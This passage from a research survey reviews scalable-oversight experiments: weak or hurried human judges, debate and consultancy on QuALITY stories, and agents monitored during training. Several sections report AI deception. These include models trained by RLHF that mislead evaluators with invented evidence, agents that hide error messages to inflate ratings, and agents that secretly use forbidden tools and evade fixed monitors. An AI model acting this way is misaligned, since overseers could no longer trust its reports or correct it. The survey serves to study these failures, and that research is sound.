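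Partitioned supervision still includes a feature of real oversight that Bowman's experiment left out. The people who check advanced AI will probably know some things very well, and they may recognize the limits of their knowledge better than someone who has never studied the subject.

### Training a strong model on non-experts' labels

All of these people judged answers or estimated accuracy, but the test with third graders that Burns and colleagues suggested would train a model on people's labels. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a strong language model on a large set of labels from people who lack the necessary knowledge and then measured how much of the performance gap it recovered. Recent work on weak labels, such as Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026), still uses small models as supervisors.

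Ordinary RLHF trains strong models on human ratings, often from non-experts. But developers usually have no ground truth to compare those ratings with, so they cannot calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

The closest test is the experiment on blog authors in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Five people labeled 48 posts with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss, and another 100 posts with 60% accuracy. A strong model reached 80% when its prompt contained correct labels but scored lower when it contained the human labels. A method that used no human labels also reached 80%, so the model already had the ability, and the human labels failed to elicit it.

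This task represents superhuman AI better than an exam does, because the participants' difficulty doesn't come from having skipped a course. However, the test is small, and the labels served only as examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels might average out some errors, unless people all misjudged the same posts.

Recchia and colleagues tried to train models on how non-experts work instead of on their answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by the two best performers in their web-only group, but the fine-tuned model did no better than GPT-4o asked directly. They also showed GPT-3.5 examples of participants' conversations and told it to question an AI system in the same way. None of the 192 participants' examples raised its accuracy by the 10 percentage points needed for a bonus. The best raised it from 75% to 84.9%, probably because the long conversation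 made the model reconsider its first answer.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to the missing experiment. The SciQ experiment used 13,000 labels. If supervisors answered one question a minute at $20 an hour, the minimum rate in Bowman's experiment, that many labels would cost about $4,300. They would cost about $227,500 at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, but that rate was for careful research, which these supervisors don't need to do.

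Finding a suitable task may be harder. The strong model must know the subject, the labelers must not, and the answer key must be reliable. Graduate science questions meet these conditions, although researchers would need far more of them than GPQA contains. They could then train one student on the non-experts' labels and another on equally accurate labels from a small model. If the two students' scores differed widely, small models would be a poor substitute for people, at least on that task.

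## People given too little time

A time limit weakens a supervisor without requiring experts to supply the correct answers, because the same person, or someone similar, can determine them by working without the limit. The limit is also easier to adjust than a person's knowledge, since an experimenter can allow 40 seconds, three minutes or an hour.

### Hurried and unhurried readers

The QuALITY reading test got both its hard questions and its answer key this way. Pang and colleagues recruited 45 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, five workers each had 40 seconds to search the story and 5 more to answer.

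Another three to five workers read the whole story before answering. They spent about 50 to 60 minutes on a story and its 20 questions, and their majority answer became the answer key. The researchers dropped 883 questions that had no majority answer or that most of these readers found unclear or unanswerable.

Both groups came from the same pool of workers, so time was the main difference between them. Asking the same person twice would be a closer comparison than using two groups, but a hasty first answer could bias the second, since Recchia and colleagues suspected confirmation bias in their participants.

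The unhurried readers also estimated how much of the story each question required. They judged that a question required at least a third of the story in 26% of their ratings for hard questions and 22% for easy ones. Most hard questions therefore seem to depend on a part of the story that a person could read in under ten minutes, and the hurried readers' main problem was probably finding that part.

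The "hard" label is imprecise because it depends on only five hurried readers. If each had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 32% chance that at least three would get it wrong and the question would count as hard. Experimenters who use the hard half should therefore test their own participants under their own time limit.

### Arguments under a 90-second limit

If hurried readers cannot find the evidence, someone who has read the story could point them to it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works when one of two advisers argues for a wrong answer.

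Fourteen experienced writers read QuALITY stories and argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Each wrong answer they were assigned had either been chosen by at least three of the five hurried readers or been judged the best wrong option by most unhurried readers. Hurried readers can therefore make the same mistake, and a student trained on their labels could learn it.

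The 194 judges could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the story and up to 30 more to choose an answer. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges could click on a quotation to go to its place in the story.

Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. This fits the idea that hurried readers mainly need help finding the evidence.

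Reading the arguments also takes up some of the judge's limited time. At 240 words a minute, two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read, nearly half the time available. But the median judge finished in 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 seconds without them, so many judges probably did not read them in full. In a follow-up survey, judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them. A quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments.

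These times also raise doubt about whether the time limit made the judges weak. Even with only the story, the median judge stopped after 69 seconds. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy, though Parrish and colleagues suggest that 120 seconds may still be too short to help.

The pay may also have encouraged judges to rush. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. A judge who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour, while one who took 60 seconds and was right 60% of the time would earn $23.40. An experimenter who wants to study the effect of too little time needs to confirm that people use all the time they get and would do better with more.

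The first study used only one turn, so it left open whether debate fails because the two arguments never respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments. The researchers concluded that debate does not help with reading questions, but the second round also gave judges more to read. The first study concluded more cautiously that its result was not strong evidence against debate in general. Debates in which the judge never sees the story have produced better results.

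### A model trained on hurried approval

The writers in these studies had little chance to learn what hurried judges would accept, but a language model can learn it over thousands of rounds of training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns to mislead its evaluators without anyone intending it.

In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between the correct answer to a QuALITY question and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run the program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

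Both models first learned to imitate human examples, then trained by trial and error on a reward meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

People then evaluated answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how their verdicts changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only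 questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

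Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval was mostly unwarranted. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Lack of effort does not explain the decline. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible people do not explain the decline either.

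Wen and colleagues also found that training changed the reading model's arguments for wrong answers. The arguments had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but after training they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One used made-up statistics to support a false claim about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

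The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students usually looked for first. Since the programs were hard to read, the students relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but all of the evaluator's own tests. A program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but was easier to recognize as wrong.

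### Two unit tests in place of a programmer

The programming experiment contains a second artificial supervisor. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they observed how their evaluators worked and based a rule on it. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem. A test counted as simpler if more of the original model's programs passed it.

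The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts, so by this measure it predicted a hurried student's verdict less well than the rule did.

Choosing a supervisor's flaws this way is better than guessing them, as the designers of most planted-error experiments had to do. The evidence for the rule also goes beyond correlation, because the model trained on it misled real people without ever having seen their test cases.

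People sometimes reject correct programs, but the rule never does, because a correct program passes every APPS test, including the two simplest. The rule can err only by approving bad work, the kind of error that did the most lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The correlation doesn't show that the rule and the students approve the same bad programs, since some of it comes from programs that both rightly accept. Calculating it for incorrect programs alone would be more informative.

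### A dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues present their result as a consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and repeating part of the reading experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but argue that Wen and colleagues' training setup made honest improvement nearly impossible.

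They found two main problems in the reading task. First, the code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, or word fragments, although the average story has 5,159. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Second, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

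A model in this position can do little except guess and defend its guess well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward rose.

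Another run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The researchers did not test these separately.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluations, its training on verdicts about story arguments, or its programming experiment. They found that the study's code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

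The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that a person with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the story is a realistic supervisor. They also said that training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortened one.

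The argument about realistic supervision has some merit, but it equates a supervisor with little time with one that has no access. The human evaluators had the story for three minutes, so their information gap was only partial, unlike that of a reward model that is never given the story.

The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. The model was supposed to know more than its supervisor, but it trained on less than a tenth of a typical story, while its evaluators could look through the whole story.

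The reading results therefore provide little evidence about how a capable model would behave if hurried people trained it. They are still evidence that people with three minutes and the full text often accept a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the actual program, but it needs repeating with complete problem descriptions.

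### Mistakes that more time would fix

A time limit reproduces several weaknesses that supervisors of advanced AI will probably have. Hurried people rely on a few easy checks, miss errors outside those checks, and trust arguments that are internally consistent. Developers already get some of their feedback from hurried people. Wen and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena users may spend only about a minute on an evaluation.

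However, a time limit does not reduce a person's knowledge or reasoning skill, so it cannot represent someone who could spend a month on a proof in unfamiliar mathematics and still not know whether it was correct.

People working under a time limit make some mistakes that they would have made without it. Some of the students in the programming experiment, for example, might have missed the same bugs with a whole day per program. Wen and colleagues set only one time limit for each task, so their results do not distinguish these mistakes from the ones the limit caused. They also acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability.

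A simple extension would separate lack of time from lack of ability. Evaluators could give a verdict after three minutes, another after ten, and a final one when they felt finished. Mistakes that disappeared by the final verdict would be due to the time limit, and those that remained would suggest a lack of ability. A second group that gave only a final verdict would show whether giving early verdicts had biased the first group's final ones. The same design could test whether an aid still helps people who have enough time.

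### Ten minutes to check a day's work

The amount of work the supervisor has to check also affects how realistic a time limit is. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

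*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The table compares the time limits in the reading experiments with the 15 to 30 minutes it takes to read a typical QuALITY story. The last row compares a ten-minute check with the 27-hour task being checked.

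| Supervisor | Time allowed | Length of the work | Share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers in Pang and colleagues | 40 seconds | 15–30 minutes | 2–4% |
| Judges in the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues | 90 seconds | 15–30 minutes | 5–10% |
| Reading evaluators in Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 15–30 minutes | 10–20% |
| Timed readers in Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 15–30 minutes | 17–33% |
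| Reviewer of a task at the latest time horizon | 10 minutes | 27 hours | 0.6% |

The comparison is rough, because reading a story differs from completing a software project, and checking work can be much faster than doing it. The gap is still large. A reviewer would need about three to five hours per task to have the same share of time as the reading evaluators in the Wen study. At the current rate of growth, time horizons would increase tenfold in a year. A reviewer who spent a tenth of the task's length on checking would then need 27 hours, which is how long an expert takes to complete a whole task at today's time horizon.

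*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Ten minutes would be between 0.3% and 1.4% of the task, still below the share in any of the reading experiments. The doubling time was more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

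By definition, a model fails about half of the tasks at its time horizon, so review matters a lot for tasks of this length. Suppose a reviewer approved 47.9% of failures, as the students did after the model's training. Out of 100 attempts, about 50 would fail, and the reviewer would approve about 24 of those. The students were checking short programs, so a reviewer with ten minutes for a much larger project might do worse. Automatic tests could catch many of the failures, but only on tasks that have such tests.

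Longer tasks also make it more expensive to get correct answers from unhurried people. Each QuALITY question cost $9.10 to write and validate. Having an expert repeat a 27-hour task to check it would cost $2,700 at $100 an hour. Doing this for 250 tasks, the number of questions that Wen and colleagues sampled for each dataset, would cost $675,000. On some of METR's tasks, no human attempt succeeded, so the researchers had to estimate the completion time. For such tasks, even unhurried people may not give experimenters a correct answer to compare with the hurried one.

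## Judges and labelers who see only part of the evidence

Someone given the whole story for three minutes can still search it for the right passage. Other experiments hide the story from the judge. Two debaters, who may be people or AI systems, read the story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose, which software checks against the text.

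### Hiding the story

A judge who knows nothing about the story should choose correctly between two answers about half the time. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read it would score only about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or are marked with the wrong answer. That leaves room for a method such as debate to raise the judge's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

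Experimenters can adjust the gap by changing how much the debaters may quote. In the Michael study, each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round, so they would need about 55 rounds to reveal all of it. Judges decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score.

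*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning ability intact. The judge can therefore be as intelligent as the debaters. The same model can play both judge and debater, which is impossible when the judge is weaker because it is a smaller model.

Khan and colleagues' version of the quotation check searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels each quotation as verified or unverified. They told judges to trust only the verified ones. Without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. But the check shows only that the words appear in the text. A debater can still quote a character who is lying, or stop just before the sentence that changes the meaning.

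### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and gave a probability for each answer after every round. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant had twice as much space per turn as each debater. They also ran both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but kept human judges.

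| Who argued | Procedure | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80 |

With people arguing, debate beat consultancy by 10 points, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4, there was no significant difference.

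GPT-4's consultancies went well mainly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer, judges were right only 74% of the time, because they could catch a clumsy lie but had no equally clear sign that a consultant was honest. GPT-4 also made poor use of the story. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

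These results suggest that consultancy gets more dangerous as the consultant gets more skilled. The researchers expect debate to get less dangerous as debaters improve, because in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. A better debater would make this mistake less often, although a better opponent would also lie more skillfully.

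Accuracy overstates how well three of the four conditions worked. The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes and extra rounds. Under that rule, the average judge in every condition except human debate would have scored better by calling the two answers equally likely at the start and stopping there.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Judges also learned the correct answer after each session, as Bowman's participants did.

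### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, which let them vary the debaters' skill. Debates lasted three rounds, and the researchers limited transcripts to 900 words so that consultants and debaters had the same total space. They selected 21 human judges from 30 trainees, based on their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations.

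The table shows judge accuracy when the strongest debaters or consultants, based on GPT-4-Turbo, did the arguing.

| What the judge had | Model judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | Not tested |

The stories are old enough to be in the public domain, and a model might remember them from training. The 48% score in the first row shows that this judge did not remember them. Newer models may remember more, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to run this baseline again.

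Debate recovered about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy without the story and its accuracy with the full story. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges who had read the story. Such judges would probably have beaten the 89% that readers without a time limit scored on QuALITY's hard questions, because the researchers kept only questions that all those readers had answered correctly.

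To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This selection did not rely on knowing the correct answers. The researchers then ranked 20 debaters, built from four language models, by how often they won.

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. They became better at defending both answers, but improved more at defending the correct one. Consultants selected for persuasiveness instead improved more at defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. This would explain the consultancy results, but the debaters came from the same models, so having an opponent must have made the difference.

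Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. They reached similar verdicts with both weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated the two far apart, so people and models are probably not persuaded by the same things.

Choosing the best of 32 arguments applies only mild optimization pressure compared with training a model on thousands of verdicts. It can only select from arguments the model already tends to write, so a deceptive strategy that the model never tries will not appear in the results.

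### Why Khan and colleagues chose an information gap

The researchers had first tried debates in which nothing was hidden. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, and on nine of ten question sets, debate did worse than having the model answer alone. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

They also tested a judge less capable than the debaters, using Claude 2 to judge debates between copies of GPT-4. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it could not reason well enough about the arguments to benefit.

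Hiding a story from the judge avoided these problems. The judge had to rely on the debaters, and the researchers could use the most capable model available as the judge. Debaters could also defend a wrong answer more easily, because a long story usually contains quotations that make it look plausible. On exam questions, debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out their own errors.

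These are good reasons for studying how debates work, but they also mean the researchers chose the hidden-story design after debate had failed in other settings. Debate's success in that design is weak evidence about whether it can overcome an ability gap. Khan and colleagues recommended testing the ability gap again with the next generation of models.

### Does debate only help the judge find the right passage?

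The good results may simply come from the debaters supplying a few sentences that the judge is missing. If so, debate works as a search tool, the arguments themselves contribute little, and most of the benefit would disappear if the judge could read the text.

Several findings support this objection. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly.

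Judges who can see the text have also gained less from debate. In experiments by Parrish and colleagues, hurried readers benefited from quotations but not clearly from arguments. Carro and colleagues point out that when Kenton and colleagues later hid nothing from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

The amount of evidence judges see does not fully explain their accuracy. In the Michael study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters did (402 characters compared with 362), yet judges were less accurate with consultants. The choice of passages mattered more. In 74% of the consultancies that Khan's human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim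 becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, even if nobody quotes anything.

The opponent therefore helps, perhaps mainly because two people with opposing interests search more thoroughly than one. Experimenters could test whether arguments add anything more by comparing quotations alone with full debates when judges have read a tenth, half or all of the story.

Even if debate is only a search tool, future overseers may need one, because they probably won't have time to read everything an AI agent produces. In the Michael study, human debates settled most questions after revealing an average of only 3.5% of the story. The researchers consider this promising for much larger bodies of material.

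This reply is convincing when a short excerpt can settle the question. One line in a log can prove that an agent deleted a file, but no single line can prove that a large program is safe, because that depends on how all its parts work together. Michael and colleagues similarly acknowledge that even an honest debater may be unable to use a few quotations to support knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's intuition.

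### Debaters optimized to win

If developers used debate to train AI systems, the debaters would learn from the judge's verdicts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 experiment in which models were trained by debating copies of themselves about QuALITY stories. The training raised judge accuracy by about 4%.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and improved their instructions. They started with 35 short instructions in seven categories, such as using logic, flattering the judge or inventing data. Debaters following different instructions competed before a judge who had not seen the story. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the less successful half of each category and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

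For comparison, they ran the same process with a different goal, rewarding pairs of debaters when the judge chose the correct answer. The instructions evolved to win usually lost less accuracy on new questions than those evolved to help the judge, and their accuracy there was often at least as high. This is encouraging because rewarding debaters for winning does not require anyone to know the correct answers.

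In one run, an instruction's success at winning correlated at 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the run used only ten questions and one of the seven categories consisted of deliberately bad debaters. Including them would strengthen the correlation even if persuasiveness made little difference among competent debaters.

In another, more worrying run, instructions based on logic improved fastest at first, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Khan and colleagues only selected individual arguments, so they could have missed a change that takes longer optimization to appear. Reedi and colleagues warn against rewarding persuasion alone.

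Other recent training experiments give the judge a different weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies a variant of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. When the researchers made the judge less able to solve the problems alone, adding a third turn, in which the first debater answers its critic, improved accuracy and brought it close to that of the ordinary judge with two turns. Extra turns may make up for some lack of ability, although Carro and colleagues report that debaters in another 2026 experiment learned to exploit a weaker judge.

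### How hiding a failure can earn more than avoiding it

Seeing only part of the evidence can cause problems even when nobody is trying to persuade the supervisor. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what an AI agent did.

In one of their examples, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then choose to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The person sees only a log, and the agent can add a standard command that keeps error messages out of it.

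Installing the driver is worth 1 point to the person, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5 points. Suppose hiding the failure subtracts 1 more, because the person dislikes being misled.

If the log shows that the driver works but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. If the person considers a hidden failure 10% likely, they will value this log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 points.

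The table shows the average results if CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to a person who sees only the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | −1.8 | 2.5 |

The agent should stop, since installing CUDA will probably fail. But training on feedback from a person who sees only the log favors the worst option, which is to try anyway and hide any failure. To that person, a hidden failure looks the same as stopping, while an occasional success appears in the log and earns full credit.

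Making the person more suspicious discourages the agent from hiding errors, but it can also penalize an agent that sensibly stops. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer scores better than showing them once the person considers a hidden failure more than 83% likely. At 90%, however, the person values the silent log at −4.4 points, because an agent that has stopped appears to have covered something up. Training then favors trying CUDA with errors visible, which looks honest but has a true value of −1.0.

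### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets a better rating by making the person overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real value so that the person underestimates its work less. For example, it might produce a long, detailed log that the person doesn't want, to prove that it installed something.

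Their main result is that if training on partial observations favors the wrong behavior, at least one of these problems must occur. The reason is fairly simple. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average value as the person sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

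J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training selects a behavior other than the truly best one. That behavior has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that feedback is unlimited, and that the person compares outcomes sensibly given what they believe happened. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. Their experiments used a simulated person and the small installation examples, and the agent switched strategies almost exactly at the predicted points. These results show that the incentive exists, but not how often a language model would discover and follow it.

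The researchers also tested a remedy. If developers know what the person believes on seeing each log, they can account for those beliefs when inferring what the person wants. In the researchers' four test cases, ordinary training never produced the best behavior, while training with this correction produced it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

Even a system that knows exactly what the person believes may be unable to infer what they value from their feedback. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the person's feedback can't be used to tell whether they value these two cases differently. The system could wrongly infer that they like having errors hidden, and more feedback of the same kind would not correct this.

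*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) connects this problem with training on weak labels, which also treats the supervisor's judgments as correct. If the labeler's errors come from seeing only part of the evidence, a capable student could learn exactly what the labeler cannot see.

### Agents that take forbidden shortcuts

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found similar behavior in language models. They trained small models to search for answers or shop online. The agents had access to forbidden tools that made the task easier, but their reward depended mainly on the final result. After training, agents on the search task used the forbidden tool almost every time and sometimes presented its answer as the result of an ordinary search.

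The researchers then added a second model as a monitor to read the full record of the agent's actions. A monitor that stayed the same during training often failed because the agent found ways around it. Training the monitor along with the agent nearly eliminated the use of forbidden tools, even when the monitor was smaller than the agent.

When the monitor accused an agent of deception, it had to quote evidence from the record, and software checked that the quoted words appeared there. Without this check, the monitor could win by making up evidence, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool. Checking quotations therefore helped with supervising agents as well as with debates about stories.

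However, this method works by giving the monitor the evidence the original evaluator lacked. It shows that a weaker model can make good use of a full record, but it would not help if the agent could alter the record or if nobody had kept one.

### Missing information and missing ability

In Khan's experiment, giving the model judge the full story raised its accuracy from 48% to 92.5%, so almost all of its weakness came from missing information. A judge without the story is therefore a good stand-in for an overseer who could understand the work but has to rely on someone else to select the important parts. The strong model can also mislead such a judge by leaving something out, a danger that using small models to label data does not reproduce.

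A judge who sees only part of the evidence is a poor stand-in for an overseer who would not understand the evidence. Michael and colleagues note that their results may not apply to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill. Their judges also started with no strong opinion about the answer, so the experiment did not test whether debate can correct a mistaken belief.

A judge in these debates knows that there is a story and that both debaters have read it, whereas someone checking an agent's log may not know that anything is missing. Lang's example captures this uncertainty better, but the log in it depends only on what happened, and a real agent usually writes its own summary of its work. That summary can be false as well as incomplete, as when an agent managing someone's savings reports a profit that does not exist.

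## Weak models as judges when nothing is hidden

A judge who can read everything the strong model reads may still lack the ability to evaluate its answer. Most experiments on this problem use a weaker language model as the judge, because people with a suitable gap in their knowledge are hard to find and slow to test.

### When a model can replace the human judge

Human judges spent over a thousand hours on the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models in every role and made about five million model calls, which would be impossible with people.

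With model judges, researchers can also repeat a judgment on the same debate, changing only the judge or its instructions. A person who had already judged the debate would remember it.

Artificial sandwiching is a sandwiching experiment in which a deliberately weakened model replaces the non-experts. It tests oversight only if there is some reason to distrust the strong model. If the two models differ only in ability and the strong one always does its best, the weak one should accept the strong one's answer.

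In a debate, the judge has reason to be distrustful because one debater must defend a wrong answer. An experimenter could also build a fault into an adviser. For example, a strong chess program might recommend a bad move one time in ten, and a weaker program would have to work out when to ignore it. Random bad moves would be fairly easy to spot, so a harder test would use moves that look good to a weak player but lose the game later.

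People who oversee an AI system also have to communicate what they want, such as the kind of essay they have in mind. Most of these experiments leave this out. A multiple-choice question, for example, already specifies the task. To include this step, an experimenter could give the weak model a goal that the strong model cannot see and test whether the strong model learns to meet it.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

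Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and offered two possible answers to each question. In three tasks, they hid a text from the judge: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a GPQA science question. In the other six, they hid nothing. Five of these covered exam questions, GPQA without the explanations, school math, formal logic, and questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sixth combined text with images.

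Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did when answering alone.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
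| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate therefore clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In those cases, every judge did even better when it could read the text itself.

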